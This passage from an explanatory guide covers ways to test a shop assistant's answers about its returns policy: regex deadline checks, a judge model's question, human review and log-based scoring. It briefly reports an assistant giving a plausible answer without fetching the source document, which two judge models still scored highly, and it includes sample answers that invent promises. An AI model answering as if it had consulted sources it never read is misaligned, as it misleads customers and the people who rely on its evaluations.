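The function collects every number that comes before "day" or "days" and passes the answer only if 30 is the sole result. This is stricter than searching for "30 days", which would also pass "You have 30 days, or 60 days with a loyalty card."

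In the second test, a judge model receives the policy, the answer and the question "Does the answer promise the customer anything that the policy does not state?" The answer passes if the judge outputs "no". In the third part, someone who knows the policy reviews the failures and a random sample of the passes.

The table shows the expected results if the judge makes no mistakes. It includes two more answers that expose the limits of the automatic tests.

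| Answer | Deadline check | Judge's question | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | Pass | Pass | Good |
| B (60 days) | Fail | Fail | Wrong deadline |
| C (free postage) | Pass | Fail | Invented promise |
| D (opening hours) | Fail | Probably pass | Off topic |
| "You have thirty days with the original receipt for a full refund." | Fail | Pass | Good |
| "You have 30 days." | Pass | Pass | Receipt missing |

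The two automatic tests together pass A and fail B, C and D. A strict pre-built evaluator, Ragas' faithfulness rule with a threshold of 1, should give the same results, so the custom tests are no more accurate on these four answers.

Criteria written for the application have other advantages. The judge's question should allow polite offers of help, which a strict groundedness rule may reject. When a deadline check fails, the developer also knows what is wrong. But the judge can still miss the free postage, so the developer needs to check this test with planted errors too.

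The answer "You have 30 days" passes both automatic tests, and only the human reader notices that it doesn't mention the receipt. The developer can then add a check for the word "receipt". This makes use of criteria drift, because the new test comes from an answer nobody had anticipated.

The deadline check works for only one question, so 200 questions could need 200 such checks, while the judge's question works for any answer about the shop's policies. It makes sense to write exact checks for the few facts where an error would most harm the shop or its customers, and to use the judge's question for the rest.

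### What code can check without a judge

Code can replace a judge when a rule fully describes a correct result. Examples are a required number, a valid data format, a maximum length or a banned phrase. The EvalGen participants generally preferred code for such checks and a judge for vaguer criteria. In Google's example, a judge checks whether a summary has exactly four sentences, which code could count at almost no cost. The code would need some care, though, because a program that counts full stops would find five in answer D, which contains "a.m." and "p.m."

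Code can also check what an assistant did. For an assistant that is supposed to save a new contact, Husain and Shankar suggest querying the database to confirm that exactly one matching record exists. The query gives better evidence than any judgement of the assistant's reply, and it needs no human labels.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) applies the same idea to evidence by scoring the assistant's log with fixed rules. In one case, two judge models scored a plausible answer at 0.85 or higher, but the log showed that the assistant had never fetched the document the answer depended on. GroundEval gave it 0. The same log and rules always produce the same score, so a change in the score can't come from a change in the judge. Someone still has to review the rules, because a badly chosen rule will produce the same error every time it applies.

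The shop could use a similar check to confirm that the assistant fetched the returns page before answering. If it fetched only the opening hours, the check would reveal the cause of answer D. The check would also help assess an honest reply such as "The policy doesn't mention postage", which is justified only if the assistant looked at the policy.

Code is much weaker as a check when a correct or incorrect answer can take many forms. "We'll cover the cost of sending it back" promises free postage without using either word, so a list of banned phrases would miss it. The same list might reject "Free postage does not apply to returns", which makes no such promise. Telling these two sentences apart requires a judge model or a person.
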